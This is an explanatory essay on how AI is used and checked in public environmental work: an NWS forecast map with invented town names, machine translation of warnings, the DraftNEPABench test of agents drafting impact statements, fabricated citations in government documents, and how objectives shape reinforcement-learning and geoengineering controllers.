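Clear official messages are useful only if the agency checks them. On Saturday 3 January 2026, the NWS office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho, with a map that named two towns that do not exist. The map gave "Orangeotild" a 10% chance of high winds and showed "Whata Bod", just to the south, escaping the stronger gusts.

*'Whata Bod'*, a Washington Post story by Mellen, reports that an NWS spokeswoman said the office had used AI to create the base map on which it displayed the forecast. The wind forecast was a separate product. The spokeswoman said staff corrected the map quickly, but the post stayed up for about two days and came down on Monday, the day the newspaper asked about it. According to a news report quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1332*, observers online noticed the odd names. Neither account suggests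 that the office's own checks caught them.

The forecast was for mild winds, so the mistake did little direct harm. If it had been a tornado map, residents who couldn't find their town might have concluded that the warning was for somewhere else. The error is easy to prevent, because software can compare every name on a map with an official list of places. The NWS doesn't ban AI from public material, but it doesn't commonly use it there. John Sokich, who worked at the agency for 45 years, told Mellen that its policy is to label experimental products, and he thought the missing label was an oversight. With a label, readers would have known to be careful, but they would still have had to find the mistakes themselves.

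### Warnings in other languages

Translation errors are harder for the public to catch, because the people who rely on a translation often can't read the original. According to GAO, 26 million people in the United States have limited English. The NWS uses AI from the company Lilt to translate some forecasts and warnings into Spanish, simplified Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan. About a quarter of its local offices were taking part in December 2025.

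*From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the translation system began in Puerto Rico, where bilingual forecasters corrected its drafts. The software stored each approved translation and reused it when the same English sentence came up again. The time needed to translate a public hurricane advisory fell from 45–60 minutes to 5–7 minutes. The share of words the model predicted correctly rose from an estimated 65% before training to 95% in 2022 and 99% in 2023.

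The 99% figure measures how well the model's suggestions matched the edits of a person working alongside it, not the accuracy of public warnings. For urgent warnings, the NWS can use an automatic mode with no human editor. Lilt does not calculate the score for that mode, and there is no equivalent figure, so the best published figure covers only translations that people checked.

To fill the gap, the NWS has a second model translate each message back into English, then scores the result against the original. These scores can be unreliable for short phrases, as an example from Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues shows. The system translated "Tropical Weather Outlook" into the same Spanish phrase that human translators preferred. The back-translation, "Perspective on Weather Conditions in the Tropics", scored 6.6 out of 100 on a common measure of word overlap, where anything below 15 counts as bad.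 Another measure, which compares meaning, rated it good but gave a higher score to a French version that had turned "outlook" into "forecast". A bilingual person still has to judge which low scores indicate real errors.

People also have to choose words that readers from different countries understand. Forecasters in Puerto Rico had long used "tronada" for a thunderstorm, but Cubans and Mexicans did not recognise it, so the NWS switched to "tormenta eléctrica". Readers can mark a translation as bad, which sends it to a human reviewer, but the review would probably come too late for a tornado warning that lasts half an hour. A disclaimer tells anyone in doubt to rely on the English text, which is little help to people who can't read English.

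One experiment suggests that unchecked errors in chatbot translations could mislead people in an emergency. For *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging*, Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym (2026) had ChatGPT translate Australian earthquake instructions into Chinese and Spanish, and asked more than 110 university students to explain what the translations told them to do. The original advises against sheltering in a doorway unless it is strong and close by. Only 44% of those who read the Spanish version and 66% of those who read the Chinese understood this. Some readers of the Spanish version thought they should not open a door or walk through one, a mistake that could seriously hinder someone trying to get out.

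The researchers then asked ChatGPT to list the features of good emergency messages and revise its own work. This fixed the Spanish doorway instruction but left the Chinese one ambiguous. Still, 44% of the Chinese-speaking students thought ChatGPT's revision of that instruction was better than their own. They seem to have missed the remaining problem because the wording was fluent, and a reviewer who checks only whether a translation reads well could miss it too.

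These percentages overstate how often ChatGPT makes mistakes, because the researchers kept the passages that had caused trouble and cut much of the rest. The translations date from October 2024, and some of the errors had disappeared six months later. The text was not a weather warning, and the NWS system has specialised training. The experiment is better evidence that readers misunderstand flawed translations than of how many errors today's systems make.

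Ayvazyan and colleagues conclude that a person should revise such messages, partly to catch errors and partly so that someone takes responsibility for them. NWS officials also told GAO that translations need human review, as MeriTalk reported. Human review is feasible for a hurricane advisory, which forecasters update every few hours, but much harder for a tornado warning in Samoan at an office with no Samoan speaker, where waiting for a reviewer could delay the warning until after the tornado.

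From 1977 to 2001, Canada translated weather reports between English and French with Météo, a system that followed hand-written rules. It translated about 80% of the material and passed the rest to people, according to an early account cited by Ayvazyan and colleagues. The National Weather Service could similarly send approved sentences automatically and refer new ones to a translator, with a fallback for when no translator is available.

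Translating standard messages before an emergency would provide that fallback. From 2028, US mobile carriers will have to support template alerts in English and 14 other languages, according to GAO. Experts can spend weeks checking a template, and the sender then fills in only details such as the place and time. State and local governments have the most to gain, because they sent most of their phone alerts from 2019 to 2024 in English only, and their alerts are the ones that may order people to evacuate. Someone still has to think of the right instructions in advance, including telling people on the ground floor to go upstairs.

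## Environmental reviews drafted by AI

A US agency may spend years studying a proposed mine road or power line before deciding whether to permit it. The resulting report often runs to several hundred pages, and some agencies want AI agents to write the first draft. A specialist, the public and the official who signs the decision may each have a chance to catch a mistake in that draft before a judge sees it.

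### What an impact statement is for

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. In the statement, the agency explains why it wants to act and sets out the alternatives, including doing nothing. It also describes current conditions at the site and predicts how each alternative would change them. The agency must find out what harm its choice would do and tell the public, but it doesn't have to choose the least harmful option.

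Agency staff or their contractors have written most environmental impact statements. *DraftNEPABench* (Acharya, Lakha et al.) notes that many agencies are now preparing to review statements that project sponsors write themselves. The public can usually comment on a draft before an official of the lead agency signs a record of decision, which explains what the agency chose and why. Opponents can sue afterwards. According to the National Association of Environmental Professionals, plaintiffs must have raised their concerns during the review, so a court may be unable to consider an error that nobody noticed in time.

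Alaska's Ambler Road, a proposed 211-mile route to copper deposits, shows that better analysis can inform a decision without settling it. A federal court sent the 2020 analysis back because of deficiencies, including inadequate study of the hunting and fishing that local people live on, according to Engineering News' *Supplemental EIS poses fresh challenge for Ambler road project*. The Bureau of Land Management, part of the Interior Department, wrote a supplement in cooperation with five tribal councils, the state and three federal agencies, according to its *Ambler Road Supplemental Environmental Impact Statement Record of Decision* (2024). The bureau took public comments and rejected the road in June 2024. Sixteen months later, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum announced federal permits for it, as Bloomberg Government's *Environmental Groups Challenged in Fighting Trump's Alaska Moves* (2025)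 reported.

### How an agent drafts a section

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, built DraftNEPABench with OpenAI to test AI drafting. The test uses coding agents, which are language-model agents designed for programming. Their ability to open files, run commands and search the web also helps them work through many technical reports.

In one task, the agent must describe land use and scenery at Los Alamos National Laboratory for a statement on disposing of surplus plutonium. A specialist supplies the source documents and says what each of five paragraphs should cover. The agent writes a plan, converts the PDFs to text, searches the text for relevant facts and extracts any useful figures. It then drafts the section with citations and checks the draft against the instructions.

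The researchers compared this with a simpler method called retrieval-augmented generation. Software turns the instructions into search queries, finds the best-matching passages in the sources and gives them to a language model, which uses them to write the section. An agent, by contrast, can go back and read more if it finds a gap.

In a real review, a specialist would then have to check the draft's facts and citations against the sources, and the agency would adopt the text as its own. Specialists graded the drafts in the benchmark, but nobody had to correct one, defend it or sign a decision based on it.

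### How well the agents did

Nineteen specialists experienced in writing impact statements created 102 tasks from published statements. They wrote a marking guide for each task, with scores from 1 (missing or seriously flawed) to 5 (fully correct and complete). A score of 3 means partially correct, and a 4 means mostly correct with minor omissions.

Each system wrote five drafts per task, and three language models graded every draft five times, for a total of 45,900 gradings. The table shows the average scores. Specialists also graded the agents' work on 25 of the tasks.

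| System | Accuracy | References | Structure | Overall | Specialists' overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with retrieval | 1.90 | 3.04 | 1.63 | 2.41 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with retrieval | 1.68 | 2.61 | 1.63 | 2.21 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with retrieval | 1.72 | 2.71 | 1.46 | 2.22 | – |
| Codex CLI, an agent using GPT-5 | 2.92 | 3.23 | 3.52 | 3.27 | 3.19 |
| Gemini CLI, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.62 | 2.37 | 3.38 | 2.90 | 3.43 |
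| Claude Code, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.47 | 3.64 | 3.88 | 3.75 | 4.10 |

The agents used the same language models as the retrieval systems, so their much higher accuracy came from how they worked. Clarity scores hardly varied. Even the retrieval systems averaged over 4 for clarity but below 2 for accuracy, so a reviewer can't take clear prose as a sign that the facts are right.

The three models that graded the drafts also wrote them, and OpenAI helped design a test of its own product. Neither fact seems to have decided the result, since all three graders put Claude Code, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, first. The grades are less dependable for a single draft. A model's score differed from the specialist's by an average of 0.54 to 0.86 points, enough to turn "mostly correct" into "partially correct". The specialists also ranked Gemini CLI above Codex CLI, while the models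 ranked Codex CLI higher, although Acharya and colleagues describe the rankings as consistent.

The specialists' 4.10 for Claude Code is probably too high, because they saw only the draft that the model graders had rated best of five. Outside specialists who graded some of the same drafts were stricter on accuracy. But all three companies have since released more capable models, which would probably score higher.

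Specialists found recurring faults in the drafts. Gemini CLI put data in the wrong place, was vague about geography, cited sources inaccurately and relied on stock NEPA phrases. Codex CLI was concise but inconsistent, and some of its drafts would have taken longer to fix than to write from scratch. Claude Code made occasional data errors and wrote too much, which is a problem because Congress limits most environmental impact statements to 150 pages.

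Agents scored no lower on sections that specialists had rated as more work for a person. In their comments, however, the specialists said agents were more dependable on simple descriptions, such as existing air quality, than on sections that required judgement or combined data from several places. The difficulty ratings partly reflected length, and a long section with detailed instructions may be easier for an agent than a short one where it must decide what matters.

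### What a drafting score leaves out

The specialists had already chosen the sources and listed what to cover. In a real review, those choices can matter more than the writing. Graders also compared each draft with the published statement, so an agent lost no marks for repeating the statement's omissions. If the test had included the 2020 Ambler analysis, an agent could have earned full marks for a section that dealt with local hunting and fishing as poorly as the original did.

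Most tasks also didn't directly involve the decision. About half were only to describe existing conditions, and just one was to write a section on alternatives, where an agency compares its options. The agents could search the web, where some of the original statements may have been available, and finding one would have inflated an agent's score. The researchers acknowledge that their criteria don't fully measure whether a draft would hold up in court or suit the particular project.

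### What Interior's reviewers must do

In September 2025 Burgum signed an order to expand AI use across the Interior Department, as Richards (2025) reported in *Burgum launches AI initiative at Interior Department*. Under Secretarial Order 3444, AI use requires a "human-in-the-loop" and staff must keep oversight and accountability within the department, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*.

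In February 2026, the department's chief AI officer added some detail in *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (McMaster, 2026), which requires people to review any AI output that goes into an official document and validate its accuracy. The policy leaves most of the method to the reviewer. Its suggestions include comparing answers with independent sources and asking the model which references it used. Asking for references is weak protection by itself, because a model that invents a fact can also invent a reference for it.

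Staff "should" label documents that AI has drafted or significantly influenced. Keeping records of AI use is a best practice, and training is "highly encouraged". McMaster does not say who must review an impact statement, what expertise they need, how many citations they must open or whether they must sign anything. A manager who only skims a wildlife section could therefore claim to have reviewed it, as could a biologist who spends two days checking it against its sources.

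The department has stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. For these systems, McMaster (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan*, promises testing before use, an impact assessment with independent reviewers and continued monitoring. An AI that drafts impact statements may or may not count as high-impact. If the draft is the only analysis officials read, it is probably a principal basis for their decision, though they could argue that they relied on their own judgement and the AI only helped with the wording.

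The February policy covers the department's employees, contractors and affiliates. It probably doesn't cover a mining company that writes its own statement, so a reviewer may receive AI-written text without a label.

### Invented sources and stock phrases

In *Beyond the hype*, a talk at a conference of the national association of environmental professionals, Schramm (2026) warned that agencies were already receiving AI-generated documents with fabricated citations, wrong regulatory references and text that could describe any site. Schramm works in the field, but she named no document or agency, so her claim is unconfirmed. She would not use AI to draft full NEPA sections, the task that DraftNEPABench tests, but she approves of using it to format documents or, with review, to summarise large datasets.

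The confirmed and strongly suspected cases with public details involve government documents other than environmental reviews. Rest of World reported that South Africa withdrew a draft national AI policy 17 days after publishing it because the draft cited fake research. Communications minister Solly Malatsi said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. He promised consequences for both the drafters and the people responsible for quality assurance.

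The US health department cited seven articles in 2026 to justify teaching "body literacy" in programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy. A lawyer for plaintiffs who sued over the policy looked for all seven, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). Two appeared not to exist. Three had real authors but named journals that had never published them, and the similar articles she found elsewhere did not support the department's claims. One dealt with infection rates among adults with several partners, although the department had cited it in a claim about teenagers' decisions.

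Judge Christopher Cooper called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", which is a strong suspicion but not a finding that AI wrote them. Software can check whether an article exists, and would probably have flagged all five references. Detecting that a real article is about the wrong population is much harder to automate. In an environmental review, for example, a real study of salmon in a large river might be cited as evidence about trout in a mountain stream. A fisheries biologist would have to read the study to notice the error.

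### What a court examines

Courts generally review the administrative record, the documents behind the agency's decision, to decide whether the environmental analysis was unreasonable or unsupported, as the Congressional Research Service explains. The judge doesn't redo the analysis, but can send the decision back, cancel it or halt the project if the analysis fails that test.

Stock phrases are a legal risk even when every sentence is true. In December 2025 a federal court in Montana cancelled approvals for a forest project near Yellowstone because the record lacked specific analysis, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Montana Decision Reaffirms That Federal Environmental Laws Require Specific, Record Based Analyses*. The record fell short partly because it didn't locate the roads, and the effect on wildlife depended on where they went. The case didn't involve AI, but a draft with the phrase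 "may affect wildlife" and no road locations would have the same weakness.

AI could also weaken the record by inventing a study, which would leave any conclusion that depends on it without support. If nobody recorded what the reviewer checked, the agency will struggle to show that a person did the reasoning. But records could also hurt the agency, because the public may be able to obtain AI prompts and outputs under freedom of information law. A log of a specialist's corrections would help the agency in court, but opponents could use a log showing that someone accepted 40 pages in three minutes. Schramm notes that AI tools can also search an entire record for contradictions, so opponents may find mistakes they once would have missed.

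In 2025 the Supreme Court made agencies' decisions harder to overturn. In *Seven County*, a case about an 88-mile railway for carrying crude oil out of Utah, it told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of their reviews. Zeeh (2026) suggests that the Court deliberately weakened environmental review. Jaffe (2026), in *How Much Deference To Agency NEPA Decisions After Seven County*, concludes that agencies now get more deference, but not unlimited deference. Judges defer partly because agencies have expert staff, and that reason is weaker if a model chose what to include and no expert examined the choice. Beveridge & Diamond consider it an open question how courts will treat decisions that rely on AI.

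Two federal rulings from 2026 give some indication of how courts may treat agencies' use of AI, though both concerned grants. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026) reports that in May a judge in New York criticised officials for using ChatGPT when choosing which humanities grants to cancel. She blocked the cancellations because they were unconstitutional and the officials had no authority to direct them. In the health case, *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) partly blocked the policy until a final ruling. Cooper found that the policy was probably arbitrary for several reasons, including the lack of evidence that the required approach worked. Neither judge had to decide whether an agency may rely on a properly checked AI draft.

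### Public comments

Public comment can expose mistakes long before a lawsuit, particularly when local people know the site better than the review's writers do. But specialists have to sort and answer the comments, and members of the public now add to the volume by using AI to write them. *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (2025) examines how AI could help specialists with this work, and warns that misconstruing or ignoring people's concerns could lead to lawsuits and lost trust.

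Using AI both to draft a review and to sort the public comments on it would create a risk that errors in the draft go uncorrected. Suppose an AI agent's draft says that nobody fishes in a certain stream, and a resident writes in to say that her family does. If a second AI system files her letter under "general opposition", the specialist who could have corrected the draft may never read it.

Rule changes may also reduce comments. In February 2026 Interior confirmed that it had rescinded more than 80% of its NEPA regulations, moving most of them into a handbook. Environmental groups and Democratic state attorneys general have challenged the changes, partly because they expect less public participation, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Interior trims environmental reviews to speed project development* (2026).

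### Better analysis or a quicker signature

Supporters argue that AI drafting would free specialists for harder work. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) makes this case but accepts that the systems still need human oversight. The claim is plausible, since a hydrologist who no longer has to retype rainfall records could spend the time checking whether the groundwater model suits the site.

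The published time savings are modest. OpenAI reports that agents could save one to five hours per subsection, and TechInformed reports a saving of about 15% of drafting time. If both figures describe the same work, a subsection takes a specialist roughly 7 to 33 hours without the agents. The agents finished their drafts in 8 to 14 minutes on average, so specialists evidently still spend most of those hours working after the agent has produced a draft.

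Critics can object that agencies might use those savings to cut staff. If ten specialists who spend all their time drafting become 15% quicker, they gain the equivalent of one and a half people for harder analysis. But if the agency has meanwhile cut three of the ten, the remaining seven can do only what about eight did before. They would have to make up the shortfall by checking less, and automation bias would make them more likely to approve a polished draft without proper scrutiny.

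Beveridge & Diamond report that faster reviews and staff cuts have already strained agencies. The incentives also favour speed. Congress has set a two-year deadline for most impact statements, and a project's sponsor can sue if the agency misses it but has little reason to complain about careless checking if approval comes quickly. Burgum's order praises AI for helping teams "reduce manual review work", and McMaster's policy suggests exploring rewards for staff who accept risk responsibly to speed up progress, but neither official proposes rewarding staff who find false citations.

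Agencies could record how long specialists spend on each AI-drafted section and what they change. If corrections become rarer, the drafts may have improved, or reviewers may have stopped looking for errors. To find out which, an agency could give a few finished sections to a second specialist with no deadline and count the errors the first one missed.

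## Who sets the goals, from a fish stock to the global climate

An environmental impact statement describes what each alternative would do and leaves an official to decide which effects matter most. Before software can recommend an action, someone must express that judgement as an equation, called an objective function, or a reward in reinforcement learning. The equation combines an action's predicted results into one score, and the software searches for the action that scores highest.

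### How a goal becomes a number

In *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), several simulated emitters learn how far to cut their emissions. Each one's reward is the negative of three costs: damage from climate disasters, the cost of climate policy and the cost of preventing damage. The researchers set these costs separately for each emitter and also have to decide how much the future counts. In an invented example, if each year counts 5% less than the one before, damage 50 years away counts about 8% as much as damage today. If each year counts 1% less, it counts about 60% as much.

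A smaller example shows how much depends on such choices. Suppose a dam operator has to choose in a dry summer between holding water back for a town and releasing it for young trout downstream. A model predicts the share of the town's demand that each option would meet and the share of trout habitat it would keep. The software then scores each option:

score = *w* × habitat + (1 − *w*) × supply

Here *w* is the weight on river ecology.

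| | Supply | Habitat | Score if *w* = 20% | Score if *w* = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold water back | 95 | 40 | 84 | 73 |
| Release water | 80 | 75 | 79 | 78 |

With the same model and data, the software recommends holding the water back at 20% and releasing it at 40%, and the recommendation changes at 30%.

The result also depends on the scale used to score the options. Analysts often rescale results so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 100. Holding water back would then score 100 for supply and 0 for habitat, and releasing it would score the reverse. With the weight on ecology still at 40%, holding water back now wins by 60 to 40. A council that votes to give ecology 40% of the weight therefore settles very little unless it also chooses the scale.

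The council could avoid weights by requiring at least 50% of the habitat and then maximising supply, though somebody would still have to choose the 50%. Under that rule, releasing the water is the only permitted option. Atlantic tuna managers did something similar when they capped the risk to bluefin before seeking the highest catch.

### Who gains power from a learned policy

In *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy*, Chapman, Scoville and colleagues (2022) begin with a robot submarine built to kill coral-eating starfish on the Great Barrier Reef. They argue that less visible uses of AI matter more, because whoever turns an environmental problem into a reward, a simulation and a list of possible actions gains power over policy.

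Some of that power is direct, since a developer can write a reward that favours one group. Developers also set the agenda by limiting which rewards and actions anyone considers. The deepest form, which the paper calls "world-making", is the power to shape what people take for granted about the problem.

A fishery can involve all three. Suppose a developer represents it by a single number, the size of the stock, and lets the software choose only an annual quota. The software can't recommend closing a nursery ground, and harm to seabirds that eat the fish doesn't affect the score. Ministers may still make the final decision, but the developer has already limited their options. Chapman and colleagues see a greater danger in climate policy. They discuss a system that learned to keep a simulated planet within environmental limits by choosing among a carbon tax, subsidies for renewable energy and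 nature protection. A company that supplies such a system would have a financial interest in which policies it can choose.

Their argument about accountability is legal. To win a negligence claim against a developer, the victims of a collapsed fishery would have to show that the harm was foreseeable. The developer could reply that the software had changed through its interactions with the environment, and that outside forces had caused the bad decision. If courts accepted this defense, developers would have less reason to put the public's interests before their own.

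### Can the public inspect a written objective?

One objection is that policies made by people hide value choices too. When four governments set their 2026 mackerel limit, they could choose among several scientific calculations after seeing how much fish each one allowed. With a written objective, they would at least have had to state the trade-off, and outsiders could have recalculated the result with different weights. Chapman and colleagues concede that human decisions can raise similar problems with different people in charge, and that environmental uses of reinforcement learning were still mostly proposals.

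The reply is a convincing criticism of private negotiation, but a published objective shows only part of what a learned policy will do. The walleye rule that scored best for trophy fish alternated closures with bursts of very heavy fishing, which nobody could have seen from the scoring formula. Anglers would also have needed to see the simulator, the permitted actions and how the trained rule behaved, including its effects on things the formula left out.

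The legal argument is weaker, at least for policies that stop learning before deployment. A developer can test a fixed policy on thousands of simulated years, and the test records could help a claimant show that the harm was foreseeable. The argument is stronger for a system that keeps learning in use, because the version that caused the harm may not be the one the developer tested.

Chapman and colleagues recommend involving affected communities, keeping the software and data open, and asking environmental lawyers to clarify who is responsible. Few outsiders can afford to repeat the training, even with the published code, so the researchers also want developers to document how they trained and adjusted the system.

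### Setting goals with the people affected

For the first of these recommendations, the paper suggests focus groups, interviews, surveys and mapping exercises, but doesn't report testing any of them. Carl Boettiger, one of the paper's authors, later helped design the walleye rules, whose goals the researchers chose without consulting anglers.

Dam operators have more experience with shared goal-setting. From the late 1990s, the Canadian utility BC Hydro reviewed the operating rules for its dams with committees of residents, First Nations, government agencies and its own staff. Committee members compared how each proposed rule would affect fish, flooding, recreation and power, and agreed on most of the plans. People can probably choose between 15% of a town's water and 35% of a river's habitat more easily than they can assign an abstract weight to each. But agreement doesn't prove that the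 rivers did better, and the members had years to learn about a single river.

Such exercises are still uncommon. In *Agentic World Analysis (AWA)*, Zeng, Voinov and colleagues (2026) review participatory modelling, in which residents and experts build or use a model together. They write that it has worked well in some cases but that its use remains "limited and episodic".

Their alternative is a panel of AI agents in which some play the parties to a dispute and argue until they reach a decision, while others play experts who analyse the decision's effects. The researchers tried this on the Dutch nitrogen crisis, a long conflict over farm pollution that damages protected nature. The system produced two possible futures for 2026 to 2041. Both rest on the assumption that the public would largely reject measures to reduce nitrogen, but how well nature recovers differs between them, depending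 on how the country monitors nitrogen.

Zeng and colleagues rely on a full record of evidence and reasoning to expose the agents' mistakes, and they point out that human experts have biases and vested interests too. Someone could use that record to check a claim about nitrogen levels, but not to establish that real farmers would accept a bargain struck by simulated ones. An agency would still have to hold a consultation, though it could reasonably use the panel to prepare for it.

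### A controller for the Earth's temperature

Deciding whose goals count is hardest when the decision affects everyone, as with solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. In the most studied version, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it would form a reflective haze like the one that follows a large volcanic eruption. Nobody has done this on a scale that would change the climate, but researchers have simulated it many times, usually with a controller that adjusts the injections every year.

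Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues (2017) designed the controller that many later studies adapted, in *First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering*. It has three targets: the average global temperature, the temperature contrast between the northern and southern hemispheres, and the contrast between the equator and the poles. Earlier simulations that dimmed the sun or injected in the tropics left the poles too warm and could shift rainfall. The controller can inject at four latitudes, 15° and 30° north and south.

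Each year's injection starts from a plan. Without geoengineering, the simulated world warms by about 0.06°C a year. The researchers measured the haze by its optical depth, which indicates how much light it blocks, and one unit of optical depth cools the world by about 5.3°C. The plan therefore adds 0.011 units a year. The controller then corrects the plan using the gap between the actual temperature and the target:

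correction = 0.028 × latest year's error + 0.028 × sum of all errors so far

Suppose that after ten years the latest year was 0.2°C too warm and the errors since the start add up to 0.6°C. The controller then adds a correction of 0.028 × 0.2 + 0.028 × 0.6 = 0.0224 units to the planned 0.11. If the following year is exactly on target, the first term falls to zero but the second remains at 0.0168, so most of the extra haze stays. Without the second term, the controller would remove the correction as soon as the temperature was back on target.

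The controller then divides the injection among the four sites. The table applies the published equations to this example, assuming the other two targets have been met exactly.

| Injection site | Planned (million tonnes a year) | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 30°N | 2.40 | 2.18 |
| 15°N | 0 | 0.34 |
| 15°S | 2.25 | 3.34 |
| 30°S | 3.40 | 3.51 |
| Total | 8.05 | 9.37 |

The controller reduces the injection at 30°N even though the world is too warm, because in this model extra haze cools the northern hemisphere more than the southern. It shifts some of the injection south to meet the second target.

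This is a conventional controller. People wrote the equations and chose the constants, and it does not learn.

### What the simulations found

Kravitz and colleagues ran the controller in a simulation of 2020 to 2099 with very high greenhouse gas emissions. It held the global temperature close to its 2020 level, with a typical error of 0.19°C, and met the other two targets more closely. By 2099 it was injecting 51 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. The haze reached an average optical depth of 0.52, compared with a peak of about 0.2 after the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo.

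The climate still differed from that of 2020. The targets were annual averages, and they were met in the simulation even though summers were too cool and winters too warm. Rainfall also decreased. The researchers had not tested the controller in a second climate model.

*Assessing Responses and Impacts of Solar climate intervention on the Earth system* (Richter, Visioni and colleagues, 2022) used a more moderate emissions scenario, a newer version of the model and a target of about 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. Over ten runs from 2035 to 2069, average temperatures stayed within 0.5°C of their target-period levels across most of the world. The North Atlantic remained too cold, northern South America became drier and India became wetter. The controller injected most of the sulphur dioxide at 15°S, whereas the earlier one had injected it mainly at 30°N and 30°S.

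The same three targets can lead to different climates. In *Exploring divergent long-term stratospheric aerosol injection scenarios*, Lee, Tilmes and Bednarz (2026) ran two 150-year simulations with the same model, emissions and temperature targets, changing only the advance plan. The first controller had a plan for all three targets, while the second had a plan only for the global temperature and used yearly corrections for the other two.

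Both controllers met the targets. In the first simulation, most of the injection was at 15°S, and the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north weakened, though more slowly than without geoengineering. In the second, most of the injection moved to 30°N and 30°S, and the currents kept their strength. The North Atlantic was substantially colder in the first simulation than in the second. In both, global rainfall ended about 6% below its pre-industrial level.

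The two written objectives were identical, so inspecting them would not have revealed this difference. A seemingly technical setting determined whether northern Europe kept its warm current. Lee and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their targets, the priority of each one, and the reasons for their design choices. They tested only one climate model, so the size of the effect in the real world is unknown.

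### Learned strategies

Researchers have also tried having software find its own strategy. In *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem*, Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold (2019) proposed training a policy on a fast neural-network copy of a climate model. They wanted much finer control of the injections because crude schemes had caused severe regional harm in simulations. In *Solar geoengineering strategies based on Reinforcement Learning*, Quan, Koll and colleagues (2025) let a learning algorithm control the haze in a global climate model. The algorithm found stable strategies within several dozen simulations, and the best one depended on when geoengineering began.

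Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026) provide the clearest test of how the objective changes the result in *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*. They warmed the oceans by 4°C in a simplified model of the atmosphere. Software then set the amount of cooling for five bands of ocean and adjusted it every eight days. One version aimed to restore the average temperature over land, and the other the pattern of temperatures across it.

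| | Average temperature | Temperature pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Land warming removed | 93% | 92% |
| Share of cooling applied near the equator | 34% | 21% |
| Rainfall at the equator | Too low | Close to normal |

The first version did slightly better on average temperature, but it also dried out the equator, because strong cooling there suppressed the tropical storms that bring rain. Neither objective included rainfall. Dubey and colleagues conclude that designers should check an intervention's effects on variables outside its objective.

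The learned strategy gained little from revising the amounts of cooling every eight days, since five fixed amounts averaged from it worked about as well. The software changed the ocean temperature directly, so the study leaves out the haze, the response of the deep ocean and the limits of any real equipment.

The choice of training model could cause a more serious error. Under the same ocean warming, land warmed by 1.8°C in LUCIE, an AI climate model, compared with 3.8°C in the physics-based model. A strategy trained only in LUCIE would have been based on about half as much land warming.

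### Who could choose the target

Kravitz and colleagues describe choosing the objectives for geoengineering as "a task that we are not qualified to undertake". No institution clearly has the authority to choose them either. In 2010, parties to the UN biodiversity convention agreed to discourage most geoengineering, but the decision isn't binding and the United States is not a party. At the UN Environment Assembly, governments could not agree in 2019 or 2024 even to commission a study of it.

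Wealthy countries could probably start injections alone, without waiting for agreement, as Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold noted. Researchers have simulated targets of 0.5°C, 1.0°C and 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, and governments would disagree about which to choose. A country with a frozen northern coast, for example, might prefer a warmer world than a low-lying island would.

The controller favours whoever wants the coldest world, because it can't inject a negative amount. Suppose one country aims for 1.0°C and another for 1.5°C, and each runs its own controller. When the temperature falls below 1.5°C, the second country's controller cuts its injections to zero and can do no more, while the first country's continues until the world reaches 1.0°C. The economist Martin Weitzman called this the "free driver" problem. The second country could respond only by stopping the first or by deliberately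 warming the planet.

### Detecting a fault and stopping

A controller can meet its main target while a mistake elsewhere goes unnoticed. In *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, Petchetti and Visioni (2026) trained a simple statistical model to identify which of five injection strategies was in use from yearly temperature, rainfall and sea ice. They used existing simulations in which all five strategies began in 2035 and aimed for the same global temperature. With all the global and regional data, the model was 87% accurate in its best year, compared with 20% for guessing.

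The strategies became reliably distinguishable only after 8 to 14 years, depending on the data. Global temperature alone never distinguished them, because every controller was holding it at the same level. An operator could therefore inject at the wrong latitudes for about a decade before the mistake showed up in the climate record. Detection may take even longer in practice, since Petchetti and Visioni trained and tested their method on three runs per strategy from one climate model.

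Satellites could locate the haze much sooner. *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (2024) notes that a NASA satellite instrument already monitors aerosols worldwide. But locating the haze doesn't show its effect on the monsoon, and a government that blamed a drought on the injections might wait years for good evidence either way.

Faulty measurements are a different danger. If the official record read 0.1°C too high, the controller would keep adding haze until the reading matched the target, leaving the actual temperature 0.1°C too low. Operators would need an independent temperature record to notice the error, and someone with the authority to act on it.

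An emergency stop could cause a disaster. The haze would fall out of the stratosphere within a few years, but the greenhouse gases would remain, and the warming that the haze had masked would return quickly. Researchers call this termination shock. In the 2017 simulation, the haze was masking about 4.8°C of warming by 2099. Phasing it out slowly enough to limit the returning warming to 0.3°C a decade, roughly the current rate, would take 160 years unless people also removed carbon dioxide from the air. The body with authority to stop the system would therefore need enough money and political support to keep it running for generations.

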